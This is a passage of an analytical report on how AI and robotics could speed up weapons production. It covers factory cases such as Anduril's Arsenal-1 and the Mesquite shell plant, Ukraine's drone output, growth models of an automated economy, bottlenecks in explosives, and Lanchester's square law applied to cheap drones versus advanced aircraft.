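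A few people can make up for a less reliable robot. If a robot correctly assembles 90% of the 160 drones a line makes in a shift, 16 are left to repair, which one or two workers might manage. A factory can therefore replace most of its assemblers long before it can replace all of them.

Some researchers want to automate production much further. Defense One describes an early 2025 paper in which a team from several universities and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposes combining 3D printing with robots directed by AI agents. To make complete products such as small drones, the agents would choose from a library of robot skills, plan the work and learn from the results. Bingbing Li, one of the researchers, said they hoped to bring human operation "down to or close to zero", although experts would still supervise and help the robots deal with the unexpected. The factory is still a proposal,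 so it has no measured success rate.

### Arsenal-1 and Mesquite

Anduril's Arsenal-1 factory in Ohio makes autonomous aircraft mostly by hand. John Malone, who runs Fury production, called the line "automation-free to start" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). About 30 workers began building aircraft at 22 workstations in March 2026. The first one left the line on 27 July, 557 days after Anduril announced the project, according to the trade magazine Plant Services.

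On a single shift, an aircraft moves to the next station every five working days, so the line can finish about 50 a year. Anduril says it could make 150 by running three shifts, so the planned tripling would come from hiring more people. The Arsenal-1 workforce had passed 300 by October (J News Network, *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees*, 2026), and the company expects to hire 4,000 people over the next decade for this and other products.

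Malone's experience at Tesla taught him to distrust early automation. He told Breaking Defense that the carmaker tried to automate everything for its Model 3, which threatened its efforts to increase production, and ended up building cars in a tent in the parking lot. A large robot for installing wings would also make the Fury line hard to change. Anduril plans to learn from its workers which jobs are worth automating, perhaps painting or moving aircraft between stations.

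Anduril is open to automating some of its production. In October 2026 it was planning a $3.7 billion, highly automated operation to make submarine parts for the US Navy, according to American Machinist's *Anduril’s Multi-Billion-Dollar Brownfield Plan to Boost Sub Program* (2026). The Navy has been buying Virginia-class submarines since the 1990s, so their parts probably change less than those of a new drone.

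The US Army took the opposite approach at its artillery shell plant in Mesquite, Texas, promising high automation when the plant opened in 2024 (*Army inaugurates Universal Artillery Projectile Lines facility*). According to ProPublica's *Fiasco in the Factory* (2026), the plant cost $533 million and had not produced a usable shell by the time the Pentagon's inspector general reported on it in July 2026. Former workers said robot arms caught fire, dropped pieces of steel and smashed into other machines. General Dynamics, which runs the plant, says ProPublica's reporting mischaracterises its record but did not specify any errors.

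Besides the problems with the robots, conveyor belts broke down, and workers had to hit the presses with sledgehammers to keep them going. The Army had ordered three production lines from Repkon, a Turkish company, without seeing a complete line in operation. Repkon had designed the equipment for an older shell made of a different steel, and the Army did not require proof that it could make the newer one before awarding the contracts. Mesquite is therefore much better evidence against buying an automated process that nobody has yet made work for the product in question than against automating a process that already works, for which it is weak evidence.

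General Dynamics is replacing most of Repkon's equipment with traditional machines. It expects production to begin in 2027, and the Army expects 20,000 shells a month. The company has also brought in Deterrence, a three-year-old firm that promises "autonomous manufacturing systems that learn, adapt, and scale in real time". ProPublica found no sign on Deterrence's website that the firm had ever helped manufacture anything.

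Mesquite accounts for less than half of the Army's shortfall in shells. Army Times (2026) reports that the inspector general found the Army was making 36,000 a month in March 2026, against a goal of 100,000 by October 2025. The Army had expected 30,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite, according to the defence news site TWZ. Even with all of them, monthly output would have reached only about 66,000. The 36,000 figure is uncertain, since Breaking Defense (2026) reported in February that an Army official had put production at 56,000.

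### How much automation explains Ukraine's output

Ukraine's FPV drone production grew from a few thousand in 2022 to about three million in 2025, according to Just Security. In July 2026, President Zelensky said the country was making 10 million drones of all kinds a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Estimates vary because some count deliveries and others count capacity, and some include other robots. For 2025, the British think tank RUSI counts about four million drones and robotic systems. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries through the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, which is a rise of almost 270%, not 370%.

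The table compares Ukraine's drone industry with individual plants.

| Case | Planned output | Reported output | Workforce | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenal-1, Fury line | 50 a year, later 150 | First aircraft in July 2026 | About 30 at the start, over 300 at the whole site by October | Almost none at first |
| Mesquite shell plant | 30,000 shell bodies a month | None usable | Most laid off or furloughed | High |
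| Quantum Frontline Industries | 10,000 drones a year | Shipments since March 2026 | About 60, with 200 planned | Assembly by hand |
| Ukraine's drone industry | 20 million drones a year | 10 million a year, according to Zelensky | Spread over hundreds of companies and many home workshops | Apparently low in final assembly |

A shell, a jet aircraft and a small quadcopter are too different for their numbers to be compared directly, but the table shows that high output is possible without much automation and that automation does not guarantee any output.

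The main reason is that a small drone takes little labour to assemble. At Vyrii's old rate of about five drones per person per day, someone working 250 days a year would assemble 1,250, so three million a year would take about 2,400 people. At the rate of Vyrii's new line, it would take fewer than 700. These figures exclude inspectors, managers and everyone who makes the parts, but they suggest that Ukraine could expand final assembly quickly without robots.

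Money and organisation mattered more. *Game of drones* (2025), a study from the Warsaw research centre OSW, attributes the expected increase in 2025 to a record state budget of about $18.5 billion for domestically made drones. The number of new companies in the aircraft industry, where drones drove nearly all of the recent growth, rose from 41 in 2022 to 183 in 2024. Volunteers also set up home workshops when the army was short of money. In *Ukraine's DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (2025), by the American public broadcaster OPB, a man who ran a workshop in a Kyiv basement said in April 2025 that he knew of at least 15 others in the city. The workshops' share of total production is unclear, so the common claim that they make most of Ukraine's drones may be wrong. Factory lines like Vyrii's also rely on people.

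Automation probably contributed more to Ukraine's drone production than a visit to a Ukrainian workshop would suggest. OSW finds that Ukrainian makers depend on China for motors, batteries, electronics and other parts. Machines do much of the work in making such electronics. Ukraine could assemble drones by hand partly because factories elsewhere could supply millions of cheap parts.

Larger drones are harder to make in such numbers. Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At 300 a day, it would make about 110,000 a year, roughly 1% of the total Zelensky gave.

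The United States has much more money and industry than Ukraine, but RUSI reports that fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems ordered under a Pentagon drone initiative had arrived by mid-2026. Access to advanced machinery is therefore even less likely to explain Ukraine's lead.

### Why weapons are hard to automate

Frequent design changes make automation less worthwhile. OSW reports that Ukraine's drone forces use more than 250 models, and that jamming may have stopped up to 75% of all drones used by both sides in 2024. Drone makers responded to the jamming with AI guidance and fibre-optic cables that carry the pilot's signals. The drone maker Vyrii can switch its line quickly between configurations because its workers only need new instructions, while a robot would need new tools and tests. Robots that learn a new task from a few demonstrations would narrow this gap and help arms makers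 more than makers of products that rarely change.

Certification also slows change. Before a factory can deliver weapons, it usually has to show that its product meets the customer's specifications. At Mesquite, General Dynamics missed such tests in 2024 and 2025. Ukraine began requiring suppliers to certify their drones in December 2024. OSW found that the rules were a response to uneven quality, but also lengthened procurement and created opportunities for corruption. AI could make certification harder if it keeps adjusting the production process, because inspectors approved the process as it was on the day of the test. Factories may have to limit what the software can change without a new approval.

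The case for automation is stronger where shells are filled with explosive, because robots could keep workers away from the dangerous material. Army Times notes that this is done in a different factory from the one that makes the shell's metal body. However, a fault that would only damage equipment in a metal workshop could kill people in a filling plant. At Mesquite, some safety gates failed to stop the machines when workers approached. An arms maker would need much better evidence of reliability before trusting similar equipment near explosives, and technicians would still have to go in to repair it.

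Automated factories need skilled maintenance workers, even if they need fewer assemblers. If a line has 20 machines in sequence, each works 98% of the time and any failure stops the line, then the whole line runs only about 67% of the time:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

At Mesquite, one fire disabled a robot for a week. Repkon refused to share passwords for important equipment, so the American staff could not fully control the machines they were supposed to run. AI can help technicians find faults sooner, as it does on Conch's conveyor belts, but someone still has to replace the broken part. Defense One reported in 2025 that government and industry experts expected the United States to need at least seven years to build the skilled workforce for its manufacturing plans.

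Even an automated factory stops when it runs out of parts. About 90% of the fibre-optic thread available for Ukraine's cable-guided drones comes from China, according to OSW. China is also the leading supplier of the sensors and actuators (the parts that move a robot) that American manufacturers would need to replace their workers with robots.

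## How fast automated arms production could grow

The best evidence on how quickly automated production could expand comes from today's robot makers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16 million drones, 33 million wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners), 570,000 robotic arms, 81,000 four-legged robots and 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Based on growth between 2022 and 2025, it calculates that output doubled every six months for humanoids, every 10 months for four-legged robots, every 33 months for drones and every eight years for robotic arms.

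The growth figure for humanoid robots is the least reliable guide to future growth. A young industry can easily go from a few hundred machines to a few thousand, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work.

### Growth after wartime shocks

Demand for robots would jump if they could suddenly do most manual jobs. To see how factories might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at cases in which war caused a similar jump in demand. American fighter aircraft production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. For Soviet tanks, the factor rose from 1.32 to 1.91. American and European shell production was flat before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and then grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. In the cases they consider most comparable, war multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4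 to 2.2.

They apply the same multipliers to robots. Drone output that doubles every 33 months grows by a factor of about 1.29 a year. Multiplying this by 1.4 gives 1.8, a doubling time of 14 months. For established products in general, they estimate a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

The wartime cases may not transfer well to automated arms production. American car makers could convert existing plants, and the government could redirect whole industries. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster than aircraft production, but the industry took four years to build from almost nothing. The entry for first-person-view drones gives a wartime growth factor of only 1.32, but Ukraine's output of these drones grew very roughly tenfold each year between 2022 and 2025. The lower figure may describe the wider drone market.

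Early growth can also come from unused capacity, which a state can bring into use only once. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts*, Russia first raised its output in 2022 and 2023 mainly by restarting idle plants, and later growth required large investments.

Missile production has grown much more slowly than wartime aircraft production did. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, compared four missiles that the United States sent to Ukraine. Between 2022 and 2024, production of PAC-3 MSE interceptors for the Patriot air defence system more than doubled, while production of GMLRS artillery rockets rose 40% and that of Javelin anti-tank missiles rose 14%. The United States had not bought the fourth, the Stinger anti-aircraft missile, for 18 years. Suppliers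 had stopped making some of its parts, and most of the people who knew how to assemble it had retired. Stingers that the Army ordered in May 2022 were not due until at least mid-2026.

Loidolt attributes the difference to orders placed before the war, which had kept suppliers in business and exposed problems early. Money does not explain it, because the Pentagon funded all four missiles quickly. Four is a small sample, but Mark Cancian of CSIS described a similar pattern in Federal News Network's *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026). He expects the United States to need one to five years to replace the missiles it used against Iran, and less time for those it had been buying steadily.

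### Factories and precision gears

If demand rose suddenly, a shortage of factories would limit production at first. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced trial cars eight months after groundbreaking. Denain and Rivière think Chinese companies could build robot factories in six to nine months if funding were unlimited, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. Construction takes two years or more in most Western countries, but a company there can refit an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's Texas factory. About 40,000 people could build these plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Those are small numbers for a large country, so construction time matters more than labour.

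Most robot parts are plentiful. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force. The world makes about three million planetary reducers, one important type, each year. A simple humanoid needs six, so current output would be enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the number made in 2025, if nobody else bought any. Denain and Rivière think reducer makers could expand 10 to 30 times by 2030 under strong demand, because the gears don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip manufacturing. More dexterous hands would need more reducers, which would use up much of the gain.

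The shortage matters less for drones. Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 without reaching especially hard limits. This estimate covers civilian and military drones but not explosives.

They also mostly leave robots that build other robots out of their forecast, and assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. They expect robots to speed it up eventually, but only after people have built and deployed many capable ones.

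### Machines that make machines

A factory that makes 100 drones a year will have made 300 after three years. If 100 robots can make 100 more in a year, and the new ones join the work, there will be 800 robots after three years. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of growth from ordinary growth in sales. People built nearly all of today's humanoids, so their six-month doubling time is not evidence that robots can reproduce themselves.

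Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, describes how such a feedback loop might develop. In the first of three stages, AI directs human workers. It watches them through cameras, advises them and reorganises their factories. They estimate that this could double each worker's output, that better-run companies could then triple output, and that office workers moving to manual jobs could double it again. Together these gains would raise physical output about tenfold.

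That seems too high for factories that depend on expensive equipment. A forge with one press cannot make ten times as many shells, however well its crew works. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reaches a much smaller figure in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 technical series. He cites data showing that plants near the top of an industry get about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes only about a third of the differences between plants to things AI could supply, such as better management.

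In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that self-reproducing robots could double in about a year with current hardware, although they also say it could take "a few years" in the real world. In one calculation, they note that American manufacturers produce value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and machinery. At that rate, manufacturers could reproduce their equipment in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one.

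Davidson and Hadshar's other calculation uses the time a robot takes to pay for itself. A $100,000 humanoid that did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses similar reasoning to suggest that the robot population could double in months. A short payback time would make investors want more robots, but factories might not be able to supply them that quickly. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate to allow for building new factories.

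The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at very small scales. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the number of such machines could double in days or weeks, by analogy with populations of fruit flies, which can double in days, and rats, which can double in about six weeks. Nobody has built machines that can do this.

### How an input-output table works

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) bases his estimate on national statistics called input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, and can therefore control robots, but he assumes no other new technology. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the input-output method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a few percentage points. American war planners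 funded the tables because they wanted to know how quickly industry could switch to making arms.

A small example shows the method. Imagine an economy with two industries, steel and machines, in which robots do all the work and count as machines. It has 160 machines, of which 60 make steel and 100 make more machines. In one year, it produces the following:

| Product | Used by steelmakers | Used by machine makers | Left for expansion | Total made |
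|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (tonnes) | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Machines | 5 | 15 | 80 | 100 |

The two industries use 20 of the machines to replace ones that have worn out. If they put the other 80 to work as well, their stock rises from 160 to 240, and both industries can make 50% more the following year. At that rate, output doubles in about 1.7 years. If households took 40 of the 80 as cars and washing machines, growth would fall to 25% a year and output would take 3.1 years to double.

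A real economy cannot reinvest like this because it would have nobody to run the extra machines. Binder writes that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and that most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If machines could do all the work, the economy could put far more of its output into expansion. Using American tables for 2017 covering 402 industries, he finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year.

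The first part of Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, tests this result. With plants running around the clock, and allowing for construction delays and costlier mining, the doubling time is 1.2 years. It rises to 2.2 years if people also consume a plausible share of the output. At present operating hours, Binder's tables show that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years, although he writes that such a rise would not slow growth significantly.

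The economy would also have to change what it produces before it could grow this fast. Machinery is about 1% of American output today but would be 17% in the fastest-growing version. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models this change and finds that electricity is the slowest essential sector. Its output would take 2.4 to 4.3 years to double, then 1.4 to 1.9 years to double again. In the third part, he lets the automated economy redesign its production methods, for example by removing offices and using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. This could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, although construction delays matter much more at that speed.

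### What a head start is worth

Suppose two states have equal industries that will grow at the same rate, but one starts growing earlier. Once both are growing, the leader's output exceeds the follower's by a factor of:

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

A two-year lead is worth a factor of 4 (2²) if output doubles every year, and about 1.6 (2^(2/3)) if it doubles every three years. The seven-month lead in AI that Pimpale attributes to the United States over China would be worth a factor of 1.5 at the faster rate and 1.1 at the slower one.

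Binder uses the first of these cases when he writes that a two-year head start means four times the production. His model of the transition implies a smaller lead in the early years. If electricity output takes 4.3 years to double, the leader would have only about 1.4 times the follower's output when the follower began. The ratio would approach four only after both economies had grown for several more years, which gives the follower time to respond.

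The formula also leaves out differences in initial industrial size. A follower that began with twice the leader's industry would reduce a fourfold advantage to a twofold one. It might also grow faster than the leader did, by copying designs or buying robots abroad. Whether extra output would win a war depends on many other factors.

### When one part grows slowly

A weapon needs all its parts, so the scarcest one sets the number a state can finish. Suppose a drone maker has just enough airframes and explosives today. Airframe output then doubles every year, while the supply of explosives grows by 20% a year. After three years:

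Airframes: 2³ = 8 times as many

Explosives: 1.2³ ≈ 1.7 times as much

The maker can finish only 1.7 times as many weapons as before, and more than three-quarters of the new airframes have no warhead. The supply of explosives would take more than 11 years to reach eight times its original level. A two-year head start in this industry gives only a 1.4-fold advantage, however fast the airframe factory grows.

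Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, list production bottlenecks among nine arguments against very fast growth. Binder replies to one version of the bottleneck argument. If people still had to do one task in 20, he writes, workers freed from the other tasks could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is a good answer when the missing input is labour, but freed workers would help much less if it were a chemical that only one plant makes.

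*US running out of explosives due to Tennessee plant bottleneck* (Aris, 2026) reports that nearly all American warheads and propellants rely on two explosives, RDX and HMX, which the country makes at a single plant. Explosives production can grow quickly in an emergency. The Holston plant in Tennessee made around 340 tons of RDX a day at its peak in the Second World War, according to one account in the Kyiv Independent.

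Current expansion is slower. UNN's *Poland sharply increases TNT production for NATO needs* reports that Nitro-Chem, Europe's largest TNT producer, plans to double its capacity to as much as 20,000 tons a year. In Sweden, Swebal is developing another TNT plant. It expects to sell about 70% of its output to makers of missiles and artillery ammunition and the rest to makers of drones and mines, according to Defense News' *Swedish, Polish firms invest in TNT plants to quench Europe's ammo thirst* (2026). *Swebal signs long-term TNT supply deal with ABX Dynamics* (Singsit, 2026) reports that a producer of drone munitions agreed in December to buy from the plant before it was built.

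New plants also need suppliers. Grosswald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* questions whether Europe has enough concentrated nitric acid for the explosives factories it is building. It also notes that the German arms maker Rheinmetall has delayed its target of 1.5 million shells a year from 2027 to 2030.

The number of American companies making solid rocket motors fell from six in 1995 to two in 2017. New companies have since entered the market, but Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026) describes how they depend on the same few suppliers. Only one American company makes ammonium perchlorate, a key propellant ingredient. An explosion at another supplier killed 16 people in October 2025. Northrop Grumman, one of the two established makers, plans to double its motor output over four years, or about 19% a year, close to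 the rate for explosives in the example above.

Money can remove some of these limits quickly. After the other established maker, L3Harris, paid for new tooling at a supplier of motor cases, that supplier's monthly output rose by 1,000%. Limits on chemical supplies are harder to remove, because a propellant has 10 to 12 finely balanced ingredients, and a maker that changes its source of aluminium powder may have to retest the propellant, the motor and the missile. Helicon, a small company that wants to become the second source of a common binder, says it would need 18 months to two years after receiving funding. AI could help chemists find a new formula, but makers would still have to test-fire motors that use it.

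**Chips.** Missiles often contain old chips that commercial makers have stopped producing, which is one reason Stinger production was slow to restart. GMLRS programme managers bought a lifetime supply of one type to avoid this problem. The AI running an automated economy would instead need large numbers of advanced chips. Binder, replying to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, doubted that chips would hold back growth, because they make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs. But he acknowledged that he might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector of his tables. This is a serious weakness when the method is applied to weapons, since a table of about 400 industries groups rocket propellant ingredients with many ordinary chemicals.

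Electric motors in drones and robots use strong magnets made with rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates. China restricted exports in April and October 2025. CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* reports that investment announcements followed, but that American and allied efforts to secure supply are at an early stage. Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much costlier minerals would barely slow an automated economy. He is probably right over a decade, but a state without processing plants could still run short over two or three years. His model leaves out this risk because he assumes that existing trade continues.

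Electricity supply limits the growth of arms production less than it limits the growth of a whole economy. Binder assumes that a robot uses about one kilowatt, so 10 million robots would need 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. A government could give weapons factories priority for electricity from existing power stations, although steelworks and data centres would add to the demand.

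Designers can avoid some bottlenecks. Ursa Major, a new maker of rocket motors, plans to use fewer propellant ingredients and prefers composite cases because steel ones are hard to obtain. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* (2026) predicts that cheap missiles and drones will arrive faster and in larger numbers than older munitions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* concludes that the United States cannot produce enough of its most complex weapons within two years, and recommends simpler ones. Advanced AI could greatly speed up such redesigns, but most of the redesigned weapons would still need explosives.

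### Observed growth and assumed growth

The following table shows how large an advantage a two-year head start gives at several growth rates. The first four rows are historical, while the last three depend on AI and robots that can do all human work.

| Case | Doubling time | Value of a two-year lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 8 months | 8 times | Observed |
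| World drone output, 2022–2025 | 33 months | 1.7 times | Observed |
| PAC-3 MSE interceptors, 2022–2024 | About 2 years | 2 times | Observed |
| GMLRS rockets, 2022–2024 | About 4 years | 1.4 times | Observed |
| Northrop Grumman rocket motors | 4 years | 1.4 times | Company plan |
| US electricity, first doubling | 2.4 to 4.3 years | 1.4 to 1.8 times | Model with full automation |
| Automated economy, present methods | About 1 year | 4 times | Model with full automation |
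| Automated economy, redesigned methods | 4 to 8 months | 8 to 64 times | Model with full automation |

Wartime fighter production grew as fast as some of the modelled economies, so production of a complex weapon can physically grow that fast. But the United States did this by moving factories and workers from civilian production, and it would eventually have run out of both. In Binder's model, growth continues because the economy makes its own workers, which no industry has yet done.

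Binder's case therefore depends on his claim that AI able to do every remote job could also do physical work. He notes that people have used remote-controlled arms for skilled tasks since the 1940s, which suggests that control matters more than better hardware. He adds that language models can already run robot arms. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) instead assumes that physical tasks need far more computing power than cognitive ones. In its numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. Those dates follow from the assumed numbers and are not a forecast, but they show how long the gap could be if Binder is wrong about robots. Recent progress in robot control makes an 80-year gap hard to believe. Even a gap of five or ten years would leave a state with excellent AI planners but too few robots, and its arms production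 would probably grow at closer to the observed rates.

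## What military advantage the two uses would give

A state that automated surveillance and weapons production before its rivals did could find more targets and build more weapons to strike them. It would need both abilities. If it found 500 targets a day but had only 200 missiles a day to fire, 300 targets would survive. Missiles are also of little use to a state that doesn't know where to aim them.

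Greater numbers matter most in a long war. Layton (2026), in *The New Heterogenous Air Force Model*, argues that factories build modern crewed combat aircraft too slowly to replace losses before a great-power war is over. Such an air force has to fight with roughly the aircraft it started with, while a state with automated factories could keep adding more.

AI also speeds up some military decisions, cutting the time they take from days to minutes, according to CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. A force that decides in minutes can hit targets before they move. The United States struck Iran at a very fast pace in 2026, though nobody has shown how much of that speed was due to AI.

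Uncrewed weapons also put fewer of a state's own people at risk. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), traditional aircraft in Ukraine have stayed in safer airspace behind the front lines while cheaper drones strike deep into enemy territory. Governments that expect few casualties may be more willing to fight. But that expectation may be wrong, because an enemy with no pilots to shoot at can attack factories and cities instead.

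The largest attraction of the two uses is the prospect of a lead that rivals cannot close. Such a lead is decisive if it lets a state impose its will on rivals without unacceptable losses. Whether AI could provide a decisive lead depends partly on how much a state gains in battle from having more weapons.

### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian officer M. Osipov independently wrote equations for how two forces wear each other down. Suppose that side A has A units, each of which destroys α enemy units per hour, and that side B has B units, each of which destroys β. The two forces then shrink at these rates:

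dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

The sides are evenly matched when αA² equals βB². A force's strength is therefore:

strength = quality × number²

Doubling the size of a force helps it in two ways. It doubles the fire the force can direct at the enemy, and it spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many units, so the force loses a smaller share of its strength each hour. If 200 units fight 100 equally good ones to the end, the larger side wins with about 173 units left (the square root of 200² − 100²), having lost about 27.

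A soldier with a spear could fight only the man in front of him, and extra soldiers had to wait their turn. According to the US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a force twice as large was twice as powerful in this kind of combat, but machine guns and artillery made it four times as powerful.

Better weapons can make up for smaller numbers, but the price is high. A force of 100 units, each nine times as effective as a simple one, has a strength of:

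9 × 100² = 90,000

A force of 300 simple units has the same strength:

1 × 300² = 90,000

The simple force is therefore the better buy if each of its units costs less than a third as much as an advanced one. More generally, this holds whenever the ratio of advanced to simple unit prices exceeds the square root of the ratio of their quality.

In these terms, surveillance mostly raises quality, because units that know the enemy's location hit their targets more often. Automated manufacturing raises numbers. A state that doubled both would be eight times as strong, since doubling quality would double its strength and doubling numbers would quadruple it.

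### RAND's comparison of quantity and quality

Burdette and his co-authors at RAND treat quantity versus quality as one of four basic competitions that AI could change. According to ScienceBlog, they compare 300 advanced aircraft, each able to destroy nine enemy aircraft for every one lost, with 950 simpler drones. The square law gives the advanced aircraft a strength of 810,000 and the drones 902,500, so the drones would win, but only about 300 of them would survive.

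The nine-to-one figure comes from the Second World War. Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had roughly that advantage in quality over the American P-51D Mustang, but three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to offset it. The RAND study suggests nine to one is probably about the largest such lead a state can get over a sophisticated opponent.

Choosing numbers over quality used to cost more overall, because every aircraft needed a pilot and a cockpit. An autonomous aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. The study estimates that a Chinese J-20 stealth fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At equal spending, the robotic force would win under the square law unless each J-20 were worth more than 22 (4.7²) robotic aircraft in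 combat.

The result is a good reason to take cheap drones seriously, but it is weaker than the arithmetic makes it look. One jet fighter from 1945 is weak evidence for a ceiling on quality, and nobody has measured how well a Valkyrie fights a J-20. The comparison fails if the drone cannot detect a stealth aircraft or get close enough to shoot, because its quality is then zero and adding more drones adds no strength.

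### Where the law breaks down

The square law assumes that every unit can see the enemy, reach it and fire from the start of the battle. It also assumes that each shot destroys at most one unit and that neither side receives reinforcements. The table shows how many simple units a state would need to match 100 advanced ones, each nine times as effective, when some of these assumptions fail.

| Condition | Simple units needed | Highest price per unit at which they cost no more |
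|---|---|---|
| All fight together | 300 | One-third of an advanced unit |
| They arrive in three equal groups | 520 | About one-fifth |
| Jamming stops half before they can fight | 600 | One-sixth |
| Strength rises only in proportion to numbers | 900 | One-ninth |
| Jamming stops three-quarters before they can fight | 1,200 | One-twelfth |

A drone that cost 4.7 times less than its opponent would be the better buy only in the first case. The last case is realistic for small drones, because jamming has stopped so many of them in Ukraine. Jamming would have much less effect on autonomous drones that need no radio link, which is one reason both sides want them.

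Units that cannot reach the enemy contribute nothing, and short-range units that arrive a few at a time lose the advantage of numbers. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) models one drone swarm defending against another. When the defenders' weapons fall below a critical range, the attackers fight as if they were 10 to 100 times as numerous. The finding applies to one simulated scenario, but it shows that adding cheap defenders may achieve little if they are all outranged.

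Even a small difference in weapon range can change how many drones a defender needs. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) calculates the number needed to protect a valuable target from 50 attackers. The two more realistic versions of its model require 52 and 65 defenders if the attackers' weapons reach 10% further, and 37 and 30 if the defenders' weapons do. A simpler version requires 21 in both cases because destroyed drones continue to repel attackers in it, so planners who relied on that version would buy far too few.

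Distance also makes supply harder. A factory may make 10,000 drones a month, but ships and aircraft still have to carry them to the front, and an enemy can sink the ships. The American economist Kenneth Boulding observed in 1962 that a state can use less of its strength the further from home it fights. Cheap drones tend to have short ranges, so they favour a state that fights near its own territory over one that has to cross an ocean.

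**Defences.** Lanchester's equations leave out interception, because nobody can shoot down bullets. In the 1990s Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a model for missiles, which fly in salvos that the other side can partly stop. Suppose that ten ships can each shoot down eight missiles per salvo. Together they can stop a salvo of 80, but if the enemy fires 100, 20 get through. The 25% larger salvo turns a failed attack into a likely disaster for the defender, and 25% more interceptors would make the attack fail again. Near this threshold, numbers can matter even more than in the square law, but defenders can also cancel a large build-up at modest cost.

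Some defences against drones cost very little. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that both sides in Ukraine have used nets as well as jammers against drones. A net over a road can work however many drones the enemy has built, though a determined attacker can cut holes in it. Weapons that destroy many drones at once also reduce the advantage of numbers, because a dense swarm is easier for them to hit.

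When units cannot see their targets, they fire into the general area where they expect the enemy to be. A larger force then gives the enemy more to hit by accident, so its strength rises only in proportion to its numbers. A state therefore needs surveillance to get the full benefit of its factories, and an enemy that hides well can deny it much of that benefit.

The law fits some historical battles better than others. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) compares it with records of Kursk and Iwo Jima. Its estimate of German strength in the opening phase at Kursk was only about 7% off, but its predictions often fitted the records worse than a simple average would have. A larger problem for planners is that they must guess each side's loss rates before the battle. Robert Helmbold, who studied battles since 1600, found that the ratio of forces did not reliably predict who would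 win. The law is a poor tool for forecasting wars and is best used to compare purchases.

### The case for a decisive first-mover advantage

Much of the debate about decisive advantage concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In his US Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) set out two ways AGI could change the balance of power. The testimony was based on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd.

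One possible advantage is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon". Mitre asked senators to imagine a laboratory whose new model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. A state with such a model might find enough weaknesses in a rival's computers to disable the rival's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks. This lead could plausibly emerge suddenly because software needs no new factories and can be copied in minutes. But the rival could still launch its missiles unless the attack also disabled its launch systems.

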